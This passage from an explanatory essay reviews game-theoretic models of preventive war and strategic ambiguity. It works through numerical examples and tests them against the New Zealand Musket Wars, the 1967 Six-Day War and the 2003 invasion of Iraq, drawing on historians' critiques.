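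Fear of a later war is not enough to cause a preventive war without an expected shift in power. In another of the eight examples, the two sides are equally likely to get the weapon and would gain equally from it. Both sides know that whichever gets it first will attack, but neither attacks beforehand. Δp is zero, so the left side of the condition is p<sub>00</sub> − c<sub>A</sub>, which is always less than 1.

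A large enough expected shift can cause war even if A fears no later attack. In a third example, B has a 0.25 chance of getting the weapon in each period and A has only a 0.01 chance. A attacks at once, even though no war would follow if either side got the weapon first. The risk of war can therefore be highest before either side has the weapon.

### When nobody knows what the next weapon will be

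These results assume both sides know which weapon is coming and what it will do. If A in the worked example thinks the next technology has only an even chance of being that powerful, and will otherwise change nothing, Δp is halved. The left side of the condition then falls to about 0.78, so A does not attack.

Most new military technologies change the balance between two states only a little. A state that cannot tell which technology will come next should therefore expect a small shift, and Bas and Coe conclude that wars before anyone has the weapon should usually be rare. The exception is a weapon that others have already used, so that people know what it does before they can get it. Great powers may thus unintentionally cause wars elsewhere when weapons they invented for their own rivalries spread to other regions.

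But uncertainty can also make war more likely. Bas and Coe also simulated repeated arrivals of new technologies, each of which resets the balance of power at random. When new technologies arrive more often, a state expects any lead to be shorter and is more tempted to use it while it lasts.

### The Musket Wars

In the early nineteenth century, European trading and whaling ships often stopped on the northern coast of New Zealand. The Māori tribes there were the first to buy muskets, and they began to raid tribes further south that had none. The fighting lasted almost 30 years and reached nearly every part of the country. *The musket-wars period*, an entry in Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, puts the deaths from direct and indirect causes at around 20,000, though nobody knows the true number.

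Bas and Coe use the musket wars in New Zealand to illustrate one-sided diffusion, which they also apply to the American nuclear monopoly. The northern tribes are side A in the model because they had the weapon and stood to lose their lead. That lead was bound to be brief, since the Europeans would look for other customers along the coast and nobody could stop a ship from landing. War was also easy for the attackers, who could shoot from a distance and live on potatoes, another European import, during long expeditions. The model implies that under these conditions no concession by the southern tribes could have made peace more attractive than conquest.

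Several historians doubt that muskets caused the wars. According to NZHistory, a New Zealand history website, Angela Ballara argues in her book *Taua* that the tribes fought over matters of custom, often to settle old scores, and would have done so without guns. NZHistory's *End of the wars* supports her view with the example of the northern leader Hongi Hika, who wanted revenge for an earlier battle. Conquest was already an accepted way of gaining land.

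Others question how much difference muskets made in battle. *The Musket Wars*, a programme by New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, describes the theory that Hongi's massed volleys made his forces almost unbeatable. But it also quotes the historian Paul D'Arcy, who found cases across the Pacific in which defenders rushed musketeers while they were reloading. If D'Arcy is right, the power shift was smaller than Bas and Coe assume, and so was the motive for preventive war.

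Hongi could have acted from both revenge and prevention, choosing whom to attack because of an old defeat and when to attack because of a brief lead in weapons. Bas and Coe point out that earlier fighting between tribes was usually local and short, with limited casualties, and Ballara accepts that muskets made war more destructive. But a tribe that wanted captives, land or higher standing would also have used its guns while its neighbours had none, even if it expected to keep its lead forever.

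In the model, a permanent lead would not cause war, because the weaker side would concede enough to avoid it. The preventive explanation therefore holds only if the southern tribes could have secured peace with land or tribute, and the northern tribes refused because they expected their lead to end. If the northern tribes wanted revenge that no concession could satisfy, no bargain was possible and the length of their lead did not matter. Bas and Coe say that the armed tribes expected others to get muskets very soon, but quote no Māori leader who gave this as a reason to attack.

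The model also has only two players. Destroying one southern tribe did not stop traders from selling muskets to the next, so a tribe that fought only to preserve its lead would have had to defeat many others before they armed. But the assumption that the winner keeps its gains fits fairly well, because the Native Land Court later fixed tribal boundaries as they had stood in 1840, after most of the conquests.

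### The Six-Day War

Between 5 and 10 June 1967, Israel defeated Egypt, Syria and Jordan and captured territory from all three. Most historians trace the war to miscalculation. In May the Soviet Union falsely told Egypt that Israel was massing troops to attack Syria. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, sent his army into the Sinai peninsula, removed the United Nations force there and closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships.

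Bas and Coe use the 1967 war to illustrate the stage at which neither side has the weapon. Israel and Egypt both had nuclear programmes, but Israel, with its reactor at Dimona, was much closer to a bomb. Egypt therefore corresponds to A in the model and Israel to B. The expected shift in power strongly favoured Israel, and both governments had seen what nuclear weapons did for other states. Egypt should have had a strong motive for preventive war, and Israel had reason to fear one.

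There is good evidence that Israel feared an Egyptian attack on the Dimona reactor. Nasser threatened preventive war over Dimona in 1960 and again in 1966. Cohen recounts in *Crossing the Threshold* that Israeli intelligence officers did not take the threat of full-scale war very seriously, but thought an air attack on the reactor was realistic. Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli chief of staff, worried that much of the world would side with Egypt if it bombed Dimona.

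During the crisis, aircraft flew over the reactor on 17 and 26 May, and Israeli fighters failed to stop them. Cohen's later essay for the Wilson Center, *The 1967 Six-Day War*, reports that on 26 May a senior Israeli general warned that at least 40 Egyptian aircraft might attack Dimona, possibly that night. Egyptian memoirs indicate that Nasser had planned an air attack on Israel for 27 May but cancelled it after American and Soviet warnings. The main targets were air bases and, Cohen thinks, probably Dimona.

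*Missing the mark* (Elbahtimy, 2018) draws on first-hand Egyptian accounts of the country's decisions and concludes that the Dimona reactor had only a marginal role in Egypt's path to war. Egyptian planners studied an attack on the reactor but cancelled it. The plan does not refute this conclusion, because a state that expected a conventional war would also want to destroy its enemy's air bases. The main Egyptian military and political records remain closed, so the question is unresolved.

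In a more radical version of the nuclear argument, Ginor and Remez (2008) contend in *Foxbats Over Dimona* that the Soviet Union provoked the crisis to destroy Israel's nuclear programme, and that Soviet pilots made the flights over the reactor. Daigle (2009), reviewing the book, finds the evidence too circumstantial. He notes that a Russian air force spokesman later confirmed the Soviet flights, but the flights would not prove that Moscow wanted a war.

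Records of the Soviet Union's talks with Egypt suggest that Moscow did not deliberately instigate the 1967 war. Elbahtimy, in *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War*, cites Egyptian minutes of a meeting on 26 May at which the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told Egypt's defence minister that Egypt had already achieved enough and should avoid war. Ro'i and Morozov's edited volume *The Soviet Union and the June 1967 Six Day War* also argues that Moscow did not intend to start a war.

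Bas and Coe acknowledge the dispute and say they are only exploring the logic of one view. But even if the nuclear reading is correct, the war does not fit their condition well. In the model, A attacks, while B, the rising state, would rather make concessions and wait for the weapon. In 1967 the rising state, Israel, attacked first. Bas and Coe attribute this to Israel's belief that it was preempting an Egyptian strike on Dimona. That explanation requires an advantage from striking first, but in their model each side's payoff from war is the same whoever starts it.

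If Elbahtimy is right, Egypt, which should have had the preventive motive, hardly acted on it. This need not count against the theory, because Egypt may not have known how close Israel was to a bomb. Even American officials disagreed about that. In March 1967 the US ambassador to Israel dismissed intelligence reports that the country was only weeks away. In the model, both sides know the probabilities, so testing it against this case would require evidence of what Nasser believed about Dimona in May 1967. The Israeli records are evidence only that a rising state may fear a preventive attack, whether or not its rival is planning one.

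The crisis also brought Israel closer to having the weapon. In late May, Israeli teams hurriedly assembled the country's first crude nuclear devices. Cohen believes that without the war Israel would have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and would not have built any. If so, the danger of war helped bring about the shift in power that Egypt had threatened to prevent. Bas and Coe's model cannot represent this, because it treats diffusion as exogenous.

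## The invasion of Iraq in 2003: attacking a programme that may not exist

On 20 March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq. President George W. Bush's administration had argued that the Iraqi leader, Saddam Hussein, was developing weapons of mass destruction, meaning nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Investigators who searched the country afterwards concluded that it had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) uses the invasion to illustrate a model in which rational leaders sometimes attack a state that has no weapons programme. The paper calls such a war mistaken.

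In Bas and Coe's models, the weapon arrives by chance and both sides know the odds. Debs and Monteiro make the shift in power endogenous, so B decides whether to arm and A has to guess B's decision.

### A secret decision to arm

The game has two periods. At the start of the first, B decides in secret whether to invest in the weapon, at a cost k. If B has invested, A detects it with probability p<sub>s</sub>. A sees nothing if it misses the investment or if there was none. A then either attacks or offers B a share of the benefit, which is again worth 1 per period. An attack destroys the investment, so B remains unarmed. If B has invested and A does not attack, B has the weapon in the second period, and the two sides bargain again.

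Suppose a war is worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to an unarmed B, so fighting destroys 0.2 of the benefit. With the weapon, B could get 0.6 from a war. The investment reduces B's payoff by 0.1, and δ is 0.9. A makes all the offers, so it gives B exactly what B could get by fighting and keeps the rest. A war affects the division only in the period when it happens, whereas victory in Bas and Coe's models is permanent.

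| What happens | A's payoff now | A's payoff next period, in today's terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A attacks | 0.6 | 0.72 | 1.32 |
| A holds back and B has not invested | 0.8 | 0.72 | 1.52 |
| A holds back and B has invested | 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.16 |

A successful investment moves 0.36 from A to B. This is the gain from arming, G, which equals δ times the increase in B's war payoff. Fighting destroys 0.2, which is the cost of war, C.

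The outcome depends on three conditions. B will consider investing only if G is greater than k, which is true here (0.36 > 0.1). A will consider attacking only if G is greater than C, which is also true. If arming were worthwhile for B but attacking were not worthwhile for A, B would arm and A would tolerate it.

The last condition concerns visibility. Suppose that A attacks whenever it detects an investment and never otherwise. B then gains G only if it escapes detection, so it will not invest if

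(1 − p<sub>s</sub>)G ≤ k.

In the example, B is deterred if p<sub>s</sub> is at least 1 − 0.1/0.36, or about 0.72.

If A can see everything, p<sub>s</sub> is 1 and the condition always holds. B knows that A would attack any programme at once, so it does not start one, and A has no reason to fight, however large the shift in power would be. In Fearon's and Powell's models, a large enough shift causes war because B cannot prevent the shift. Here a larger shift makes A's threat more credible, and B can avoid war by not investing.

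### Why both sides mix

If p<sub>s</sub> is below 0.72, the risk of detection alone no longer deters B. As in the earlier example of a weapon built in secret, no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. Both sides therefore use mixed strategies, choosing between their options with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its own.

Take p<sub>s</sub> = 0.5 and suppose that A has seen nothing. If x is the chance that B has invested anyway, holding back is worth 1.52 − 0.36x to A. An attack is worth 1.32, so A is indifferent if x is 0.2/0.36, or about 0.56. To find how often B must invest to produce this x, let q be the probability that B invests. A sees nothing if B does not invest or if A misses the investment, which together have a probability of 1 − 0.5q. The second case has a probability of 0.5q. So

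x = 0.5q/(1 − 0.5q) ≈ 0.56,

which gives q ≈ 0.71.

The probability r that A holds back after seeing nothing must leave B indifferent between investing and not investing. Investing lowers B's payoff by 0.1 and brings a gain of 0.36 only if A sees nothing and holds back. B is therefore indifferent when 0.5 × r × 0.36 = 0.1, so r is about 0.56, which matches x only by coincidence in this example. When A sees nothing, it attacks the other 44 per cent of the time.

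The general formulas, which Debs and Monteiro derive in their appendix, are

q = 1/[p<sub>s</sub> + (1 − p<sub>s</sub>)G/C] and r = k/[(1 − p<sub>s</sub>)G].

A detects an investment with probability 0.71 × 0.5 = 0.36 and then always attacks. With probability 0.64 it detects nothing and attacks 44 per cent of the time, which adds 0.29. The total probability of an attack is therefore about 0.64. The probability that B has not invested and A attacks anyway is 0.29 × 0.44 = 0.13, so about a fifth of attacks are mistaken.

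| Chance of detection, p<sub>s</sub> | B invests | A attacks after seeing nothing | A attacks, overall | Share of attacks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 44% |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 0.73 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Better visibility reduces war only slightly until p<sub>s</sub> reaches 0.72, where the chance of an attack drops from 0.59 to zero. Just below this threshold, A almost never attacks without evidence, but B invests about 82 per cent of the time and A usually detects it. B invests this often because good detection makes a lack of evidence reassuring to A. If B invested less, A would never attack without evidence, and B would then want to invest every time. At the threshold, the risk of detection alone deters B from investing at all.

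The drop is this sharp only because both sides know p<sub>s</sub> exactly. A government that overestimates its chance of escaping detection may still arm above the threshold.

### When an attack only buys time

An attack rarely ends a rival's ambitions for good. In the repeated version of the game, B cannot try to arm for N periods after an attack, but can then try again. Once B arms, it keeps the weapon forever.

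Deterrence becomes much harder because B pays for the weapon once and benefits in every later period. With the same numbers, A has to detect at least 97 per cent of attempts, instead of 72 per cent, to deter B by threats alone.

A can also reward B for staying unarmed. Suppose that A detects 90 per cent of attempts. B will not arm if A gives it about 0.226 per period instead of 0.2. But A can stop the reward, and the two sides then go back to mixing. If an attack would set B back by nine periods or fewer, mixing is bad enough for A that it continues the reward. If an attack would set B back by ten periods or more, A does better by stopping, so B cannot rely on the reward. In Spaniel's model of war exhaustion, a deal also fails because B does not trust A to continue its concessions, but there B distrusts A because A will recover its ability to fight.

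Without a deal, and with N = 10, B tries to arm only 8 per cent of the time when it has the chance, but A still attacks 72 per cent of the time when it sees nothing. The overall chance of an attack is 74 per cent, and 89 per cent of attacks are mistaken. Raising N to 20 lowers the chance of an attack very slightly but raises the share of mistaken attacks to 92 per cent.

More effective attacks lead to more mistaken ones. How often A attacks without evidence depends on what B stands to gain from arming, and N does not change that gain. But a longer-lasting attack is more attractive to A, so A is willing to hold back some of the time only if B arms less often. A then makes nearly as many attacks, and more of them are on a rival that has not armed.

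### What American intelligence believed, and what investigators found

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment of Iraq's weapons. Its *Key Judgments* (2002) stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons but no nuclear weapon and not enough material to make one. Most agencies thought that Iraq had begun to rebuild its nuclear programme when United Nations inspectors left in 1998. They expected that Iraq could not produce a weapon on its own until 2007 to 2009, but that it might need only several months to a year if it obtained weapons-grade material from abroad.

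Much of the evidence for a nuclear programme was Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Department of Energy's experts disagreed with them about the tubes but still thought Iraq was rebuilding the programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets, and found the evidence inadequate to show that Iraq was making a coherent effort to get nuclear weapons. It also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

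The agencies admitted that they lacked specific information on many aspects of Iraq's programmes and believed they were "not detecting portions" of them. This resembles the model's assumption that p<sub>s</sub> is less than 1. But the two timetables imply different chances of detection. If the United States had an even chance of discovering a domestic programme each year, it would have had a 94 per cent chance of doing so within four years. A purchase of ready-made material would have left much less time for detection.

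After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which led the American search for prohibited weapons, judged that Iraq had not worked on nuclear weapons design since 1991. Charles Duelfer, the CIA's adviser to the group, told a Senate committee in October 2004 that Iraq had also destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles after the 1991 Gulf War (Kerr, *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*). By Debs and Monteiro's definition, the invasion was therefore a mistaken preventive war.

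The Iraq Survey Group also concluded that Saddam wanted to restore Iraq's weapons capability once sanctions ended and the economy recovered. He meant to concentrate on missiles and chemical weapons, though he still hoped to develop a nuclear capability step by step. In the repeated game, even a mistaken attack has some value, because it delays any later attempt by an innocent B.

### Why Iraq, and why 2003

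The theory has to explain why the United States chose to invade Iraq, and why it did so after years of suspicion. Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue in *What Caused the Iraq War?* that the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 changed two quantities in the model. American leaders lost confidence that their intelligence agencies would detect a threat in time, which lowered p<sub>s</sub>. They also worried that Iraq might give a nuclear weapon to terrorists, which raised the loss they expected if Iraq armed. In the two-period example, a small fall in p<sub>s</sub> from just above 0.72 turns certain peace into a likely war.

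They explain the choice of Iraq over North Korea by the cost of fighting. The Gulf War had suggested that American forces would defeat Iraq easily, whereas North Korea could inflict heavy losses on the United States and its allies with conventional weapons. Nuclear weapons would also change less in North Korea's case, because the United States already had few military options there. In the example, if a war were worth only 0.4 to A, the cost of war would be 0.4 and the gain from arming would still be 0.36, so A would not attack and B would arm.

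Debs and Monteiro link the decision to the "one percent doctrine", attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, of treating unlikely but catastrophic events as if they were certain. In the repeated example, something close to this policy is rational. With 90 per cent detection and N = 10, A is willing to attack even when it sees no sign of arming and puts the chance that B is arming at just under 1 per cent. Postponing the attack by a period gains A only about 0.03, since it will probably have to fight soon anyway. If B is arming, A loses about 3.3 by waiting.

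American military superiority is the other part of the explanation. In an online exchange about the article, Debs and Monteiro wrote that war becomes more likely as its cost falls relative to the shift it would prevent. This is true of whether A will attack at all, but once both sides are playing mixed strategies, a lower cost makes an attack less likely. At p<sub>s</sub> = 0.5, halving the cost of war from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the chance of an attack from 0.64 to 0.57, because B arms less often and A catches it less often. The share of attacks that are mistaken rises from 20 to 44 per cent. American superiority therefore explains why the invasion was a mistake more easily than why it was likely.

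The theory also requires that B, here Iraq, be tempted to arm. Even if American leaders doubted after 2001 that they could detect a programme, the danger increased only if Iraq shared that doubt. Debs and Monteiro offer evidence of what Americans feared, but little evidence of whether Saddam thought he could build a bomb unnoticed.

### Lake's objections

Before Debs and Monteiro published their model, Lake (2010) had argued in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* that rational bargaining could explain only part of the war. He agreed that Iraq could not credibly promise to stay unarmed, but he thought this problem was insoluble because the Bush administration already believed Saddam to be uniquely evil, and because Saddam could not send a clear message to several audiences at once. The information failures, in his view, were "of their own making", since leaders on both sides deluded themselves.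 He called for a behavioural theory of war that would include such errors.

In the 2013 exchange, Lake added that everyone in the administration, and almost everyone outside it, was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. If so, uncertainty could not have caused the war, even though the belief was wrong. Debs and Monteiro replied that officials were not certain that Iraq was arming but could not rule it out. The disagreement among the agencies gives this reply some support, because anyone who read the dissents had reason for doubt, but it does not show what Bush or Cheney believed.

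In the model, A has accurate beliefs about the odds. When it sees nothing in the two-period example, it thinks there is a 56 per cent chance that B is arming, and over many such cases B would be arming in 56 per cent of them. A mistaken attack is therefore bad luck. But if American leaders ignored evidence against a programme, their estimate was too high and they were more willing to attack than the model predicts. A single war is not enough to tell whether the mistake came from bad luck or from an inflated estimate.

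The errors in the model also differ in kind from those made over Iraq. A's signal never gives a false alarm, so A attacks by mistake only when it has seen nothing, whereas the case against Iraq relied heavily on false alarms such as the aluminium tubes. Seeing nothing also makes A less suspicious, lowering its estimate of the probability that B is arming from 71 to 56 per cent, while the agencies blamed their lack of information on Iraqi "denial and deception". Lake's account of the intelligence failure fits better on these points.

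Debs and Monteiro do not deny that there were misperceptions, but they argue that these were "not really" causes because rational leaders with the same information could have gone to war without them. This goes too far, because bias may still have caused the war that took place, even though the model can show that war was possible without it.

Lake also objects that bargaining theory ignores the cost of governing a country after defeating it. In the example, A should not attack if the cost of war is above 0.36. A government that counted only the cost of removing Saddam might have estimated a cost well below 0.36 when the full cost was above it. The model takes the estimated cost as given, so it cannot explain why American leaders' estimate was so low.

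In the two-period game, an unarmed B has no reason to prove its innocence, because A offers it only what it would get from a war, so B's total is 0.38 whether or not A attacks. This is hard to apply to Saddam, who lost power in the invasion. Debs and Monteiro answer that he hoped France or Russia would prevent an attack, or that American casualties would turn the public against the war. They consider this strategy risky but not irrational.

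Lake criticises bargaining theory for what it leaves out, but he has not abandoned it. In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) describe the idea that war is a failure of bargaining as a paradigm shift in the field.

### Would better inspections have prevented the war?

Spaniel accepts the logic of the model but denies that uncertainty caused this war. He argues that inspections not only provide information but also make a weapon more expensive to build, because inspectors visit the cheapest sites first and a government that still wants a weapon has to use others. This reduces the concessions needed to keep B unarmed. In the repeated example, doubling the cost of investing to 0.2 reduces them from 0.226 to about 0.216 per period. A then prefers to keep making concessions even if an attack would stop B forever.

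Iraq had become much more cooperative by the last weeks before the invasion, and Spaniel thinks that an American government worried about uncertainty would have used the opportunity to negotiate. Debs and Monteiro reply that the inspectors' reports remained ambiguous. They add that even if the United States had known in March 2003 that Iraq had no programme, fear of failing to detect a later one might have been enough to cause war.

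Their repeated game does not support that last claim. If A knew that B was not arming in the current period, A would do better to wait, since it could attack next period on the same terms. Fear of a future programme justifies an immediate attack only if something else is about to change, for example if the troops cannot stay in place or detection will get worse.

### Were weapons the real reason?

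A more basic objection is that American leaders were not trying to stop an Iraqi bomb. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), a survey of the scholarship, divides writers into a security school, which includes Debs, and a hegemony school. Writers in the security school hold that the Bush administration sincerely feared Iraqi weapons and terrorism after the 2001 attacks. Writers in the hegemony school think these fears served mainly as a pretext for extending American power.

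Butt (2019), in *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?*, argues for the second view and criticises Debs and Monteiro. Their evidence for American motives is three public statements and a memoir. The administration was campaigning for support for a war, so its speeches show what it thought would persuade people. Butt also argues that the decision to invade came before the uncertainty about Iraq's weapons. In July 2002 the head of British intelligence told Prime Minister Tony Blair that Washington regarded military action as inevitable and that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". The administration had not requested a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, and the agencies wrote one that autumn only because members of Congress demanded it.

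Butt's other main argument is about inspections. Between November 2002 and March 2003, United Nations inspectors made more than 700 visits to more than 500 suspected sites and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. A government that feared Iraqi weapons should have welcomed the search and become less inclined to fight as it went on. Butt finds that American leaders instead took little interest in the results and gave the inspectors little help.

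The model partly supports this argument. In the two-period example, A expects 1.32 if visibility is poor and 1.52 if it is good enough to deter B. A should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.2, the whole cost of a war, for inspections that raise p<sub>s</sub> above 0.72. But improvements that leave p<sub>s</sub> below that threshold don't benefit A, which still expects 1.32. Leaders who thought that no inspections could find nearly everything might therefore have had little interest in them. This does not explain why a long series of negative results did not change their minds.

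Butt's own explanation is that the United States fought a "performative war". The attacks of 2001 had damaged its reputation for unassailable power, and defeating Saddam would show other states that defying the United States was dangerous. A peaceful settlement could not have had this effect, however favourable its terms. In the model, the demonstration is a benefit that A gets only by fighting. If it is worth more than the 0.2 that war destroys, no bargaining range exists, and A attacks whatever B does and however well A can observe it.

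Both explanations predict an attack on Iraq rather than North Korea, because Iraq was an easier opponent for either a preventive war or a demonstration. They differ on how American leaders should have responded to convincing evidence that Iraq had no nuclear programme. It should have made them less willing to invade if they wanted to prevent a nuclear Iraq, but made no difference if they wanted a demonstration. Butt's evidence on inspections favours the demonstration explanation, but some of it comes from anonymous interviews with officials, and he concedes that a sincere fear of Iraqi weapons is hard to rule out. The most useful evidence would be a record of what Bush and his advisers said to each other as the negative inspection reports arrived, but most internal American records remain closed.

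## Iraq and Israel: leaving rivals unsure whether a weapon exists

In Debs and Monteiro's model, an unarmed B neither gains nor loses by proving that it has no weapon. Iraq's leaders often acted as if such proof would harm them. They secretly destroyed their banned weapons in the summer of 1991, then obstructed inspectors on and off for more than a decade. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, give a possible reason. A state that would attack a weak rival may hold back if the rival might be armed, so B can get some of the protection of a weapon without having one. Strategic ambiguity is the policy of deliberately maintaining this doubt.

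### Who knows what

State A is a big power that already has advanced weapons. State B starts with none but can try to get them at a cost k, and succeeds with probability σ. A sees neither the attempt nor the result. B then admits or refuses inspectors, who burden B little, never make mistakes and publish what they find. Finally, A decides whether to attack.

Each side also knows something about itself that no inspector can check. A knows a, the amount it would gain by attacking an unarmed B. If a is negative, A is a dove and would rather not attack an unarmed B. If a is very large, A is a hawk and attacks even an armed B. Otherwise A is an opportunist, which attacks if it knows that B is unarmed but normally holds back if it knows that B is armed. B knows what it would do with the weapon. A normal B wants it for self-defence, but with a small probability τ, B is "crazy", the paper's term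 for a B that might, for example, share the weapon with terrorists.

If A expects an armed B to show its weapon, A can infer from a refusal that B has none. If A expects B to refuse whether or not it is armed, A learns nothing from a refusal and has to rely on its estimate of how likely B was to arm. Both patterns are equilibria, so the model cannot predict which one two real governments will follow.

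In the second pattern, an armed B hides its weapon, even though showing it would deter opportunists, because A would attack, taking the display as a sign that B is crazy. A's reaction has to be assumed, since B never displays a weapon in that equilibrium. Baliga and Sjöström defend this assumption by arguing that a crazy B benefits more from having the weapon in peacetime, so it has more to gain from a display that might prevent an attack.

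### The attacker's choice under doubt

Suppose that A's payoff from attacking is 10 lower if B is armed. Leaving an armed B alone lowers A's payoff by 5 if B is normal and by 15 if B is crazy. B is crazy with probability 0.1, and an attempt to arm succeeds half the time. B thinks that A's gain, a, is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 4.

If A knows that B is unarmed, it attacks whenever a is above 0, which is 80 per cent of the time. If A knows that B is armed but has no special reason to think B is crazy, its expected loss from leaving B alone is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. An attack is worth a − 10, so A would attack only if a were above 4. Since a is never that high, a known weapon deters A completely.

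Now suppose B refuses inspectors. A crazy B always tries to arm, and a normal B does so five times out of nine. The chance that B is armed is 0.30, with 0.05 from a crazy B and 0.25 from a normal one. Attacking is worth a − 0.3 × 10 = a − 3 to A, and holding back is worth −(0.05 × 15 + 0.25 × 5) = −2. A therefore attacks if a is above 1, which is 60 per cent of the time.

Doubt protects B from an A whose gain is between 0 and 1. If the gain is between 1 and 4, A attacks, although it would have held back had it known that B was armed. In general, A attacks if

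a > σ[τ(c − d<sub>z</sub>) + (1 − τ)x(c − d<sub>n</sub>)],

where c is the extra cost of attacking an armed B, d<sub>z</sub> and d<sub>n</sub> are the costs of leaving a crazy or a normal armed B alone, and x is the chance that a normal B tries to arm. The first term in the brackets is negative, because A would rather fight a crazy B than let it keep the weapon. The second is positive and represents the deterrent.

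Doubt about whether B has the weapon no longer deters A if A becomes too afraid of what B might do with it. In the example, if A put the chance that B is crazy at one half, it would expect to lose 10 by leaving an armed B alone, the same as the extra loss from attacking B when it is armed. Even a weapon A knew about would then not deter it, and if A put the chance above one half, it would be more willing to attack an armed B than an unarmed one.

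### When ambiguity replaces arming

The figure of five in nine follows from B's incentives. B loses 10 if A attacks, or only 2 if B is armed. A normal B has no other use for the weapon, so the value of trying to arm is the chance of an attack multiplied by 4 (0.5 × 8). If trying reduces B's payoff by 2.4, B is indifferent between trying and not trying when the chance of an attack is 0.6. A attacks 60 per cent of the time only if a normal B tries to arm five times out of nine.

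If inspections always revealed the truth, B would try to arm every time. An armed B would be safe, while A would attack an unarmed B 80 per cent of the time. B's payoff would be −2.4 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = −6.4 if it tried to arm and −8 if it did not. B would end up armed with probability 0.5 instead of 0.3.

The table compares the two arrangements for different costs of arming and leaves out the small cost of inspections. With full inspections, B is armed 50 per cent of the time and A attacks 40 per cent of the time in every row.

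| Cost of trying to arm | B is armed, no inspections | A attacks, no inspections | Normal B's payoff, no inspections | Normal B's payoff, full inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 20% | 70% | −7.0 | −6.8 |
| 2.4 | 30% | 60% | −6.0 | −6.4 |
| 2.0 | 40% | 50% | −5.0 | −6.0 |
| 1.6 | 50% | 40% | −4.0 | −5.6 |

Ambiguity reduces arming most when the weapon is expensive, but A then worries less that B has it and attacks more often. In the first row, B would be better off with inspections.

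A's interests are different. If arming costs between about 2.1 and 3, A prefers ambiguity whatever its gain from attacking, because ambiguity reduces arming and A values that more than the information inspections would provide. Below that range, an opportunist may want inspections. At a cost of 2.0, for example, an A that would gain 1.5 from attacking has an expected payoff of −2.25 with inspections and −2.5 without. Above 3, a normal B would not try to arm even if A could see everything, and the usual case for inspections holds.

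### Why inspections can backfire

Inspections are a problem in Baliga and Sjöström's model because A cannot promise to leave B alone if they show that it is unarmed. The opportunist in that model attacks because B is weak. In Debs and Monteiro's model, A attacks only to stop a weapons programme, so good visibility prevents war. Anyone applying either model to a real case therefore has to ask whether A would attack a rival that it knew to be disarmed.

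A can also send a message before B decides whether to arm. A loses nothing by sending it and B cannot verify it, so the message matters only if different kinds of A have reason to send different ones. In the example with a cost of 2.0, A demands inspections if its gain is between 1 and 2, because its decision whether to attack depends on B's answer. Otherwise it sends a conciliatory message, because it only wants B to refrain from arming. With a gain below 1 it will not attack an opponent that stays silent, and with a gain above 2 it will attack anyway.

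If A demands inspections, B is certain to try to arm itself, and the chance that it will be armed rises from 40 to 50 per cent. The conciliatory message reassures B only if hawks are not too common compared with doves, since both send it. B's own statements play no part in the model, because a crazy B would never admit to being crazy.

Baliga and Sjöström suggest that B may know its own cost of arming while A does not. B then makes a definite choice about whether to build a weapon, but A is as unsure about it as if B had chosen at random. This is their answer to the objection that it may seem implausible for a government to make such a decision at random.

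### Was Iraq bluffing?

Baliga and Sjöström apply the theory to Saddam Hussein. They cite an account by Woods, Lacey and Murray, based partly on interviews with captured Iraqi officials, in which Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but "flatly rejected" a suggestion to remove all doubt about it. He thought removing the doubt would encourage his enemies to attack. In 2004, after his capture, Saddam told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the US response to his keeping inspectors out. As a prisoner, he had reason to present a disastrous policy as a calculated one, so his statement is weaker evidence than a record from the time would be.

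If Saddam was bluffing Iran, the model must include a third player. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, an article in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, analyses a state with two enemies. One is inclined to attack if the state is weak, and the other if the state is developing strong forces. Whether ambiguity is an equilibrium depends on how hawkish the enemies are and how accurate their intelligence is. Iraq would have been safest if the Americans could see that it had no weapons of mass destruction while the Iranians could not, but American intelligence was badly wrong.

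In Baliga and Sjöström's terms, the American fear after September 2001 that Iraq would arm terrorists was a rise in τ. The same ambiguity could therefore have been fairly safe for Iraq in the 1990s and very dangerous in 2002, even if the threat from Iran had not changed.

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues instead that Iraq's leaders were struggling over how much to reveal. Both further disclosure and continued denial made it unlikely that other states would lift the sanctions. In 1995, for example, Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme that it had denied for years, which proved that its earlier declarations had been false.

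The Iraqi regime also had what economists call principal-agent problems, meaning that subordinates did not reliably do what their leader wanted. According to *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center announcement of a seminar on one scholar's research, Saddam ordered full cooperation with the inspectors in August 1995, but officials continued to act as if they had something to hide. The scholar's abstract for a talk at the University of Oxford describes disputes inside the Iraqi state about what to disclose and what to deny.

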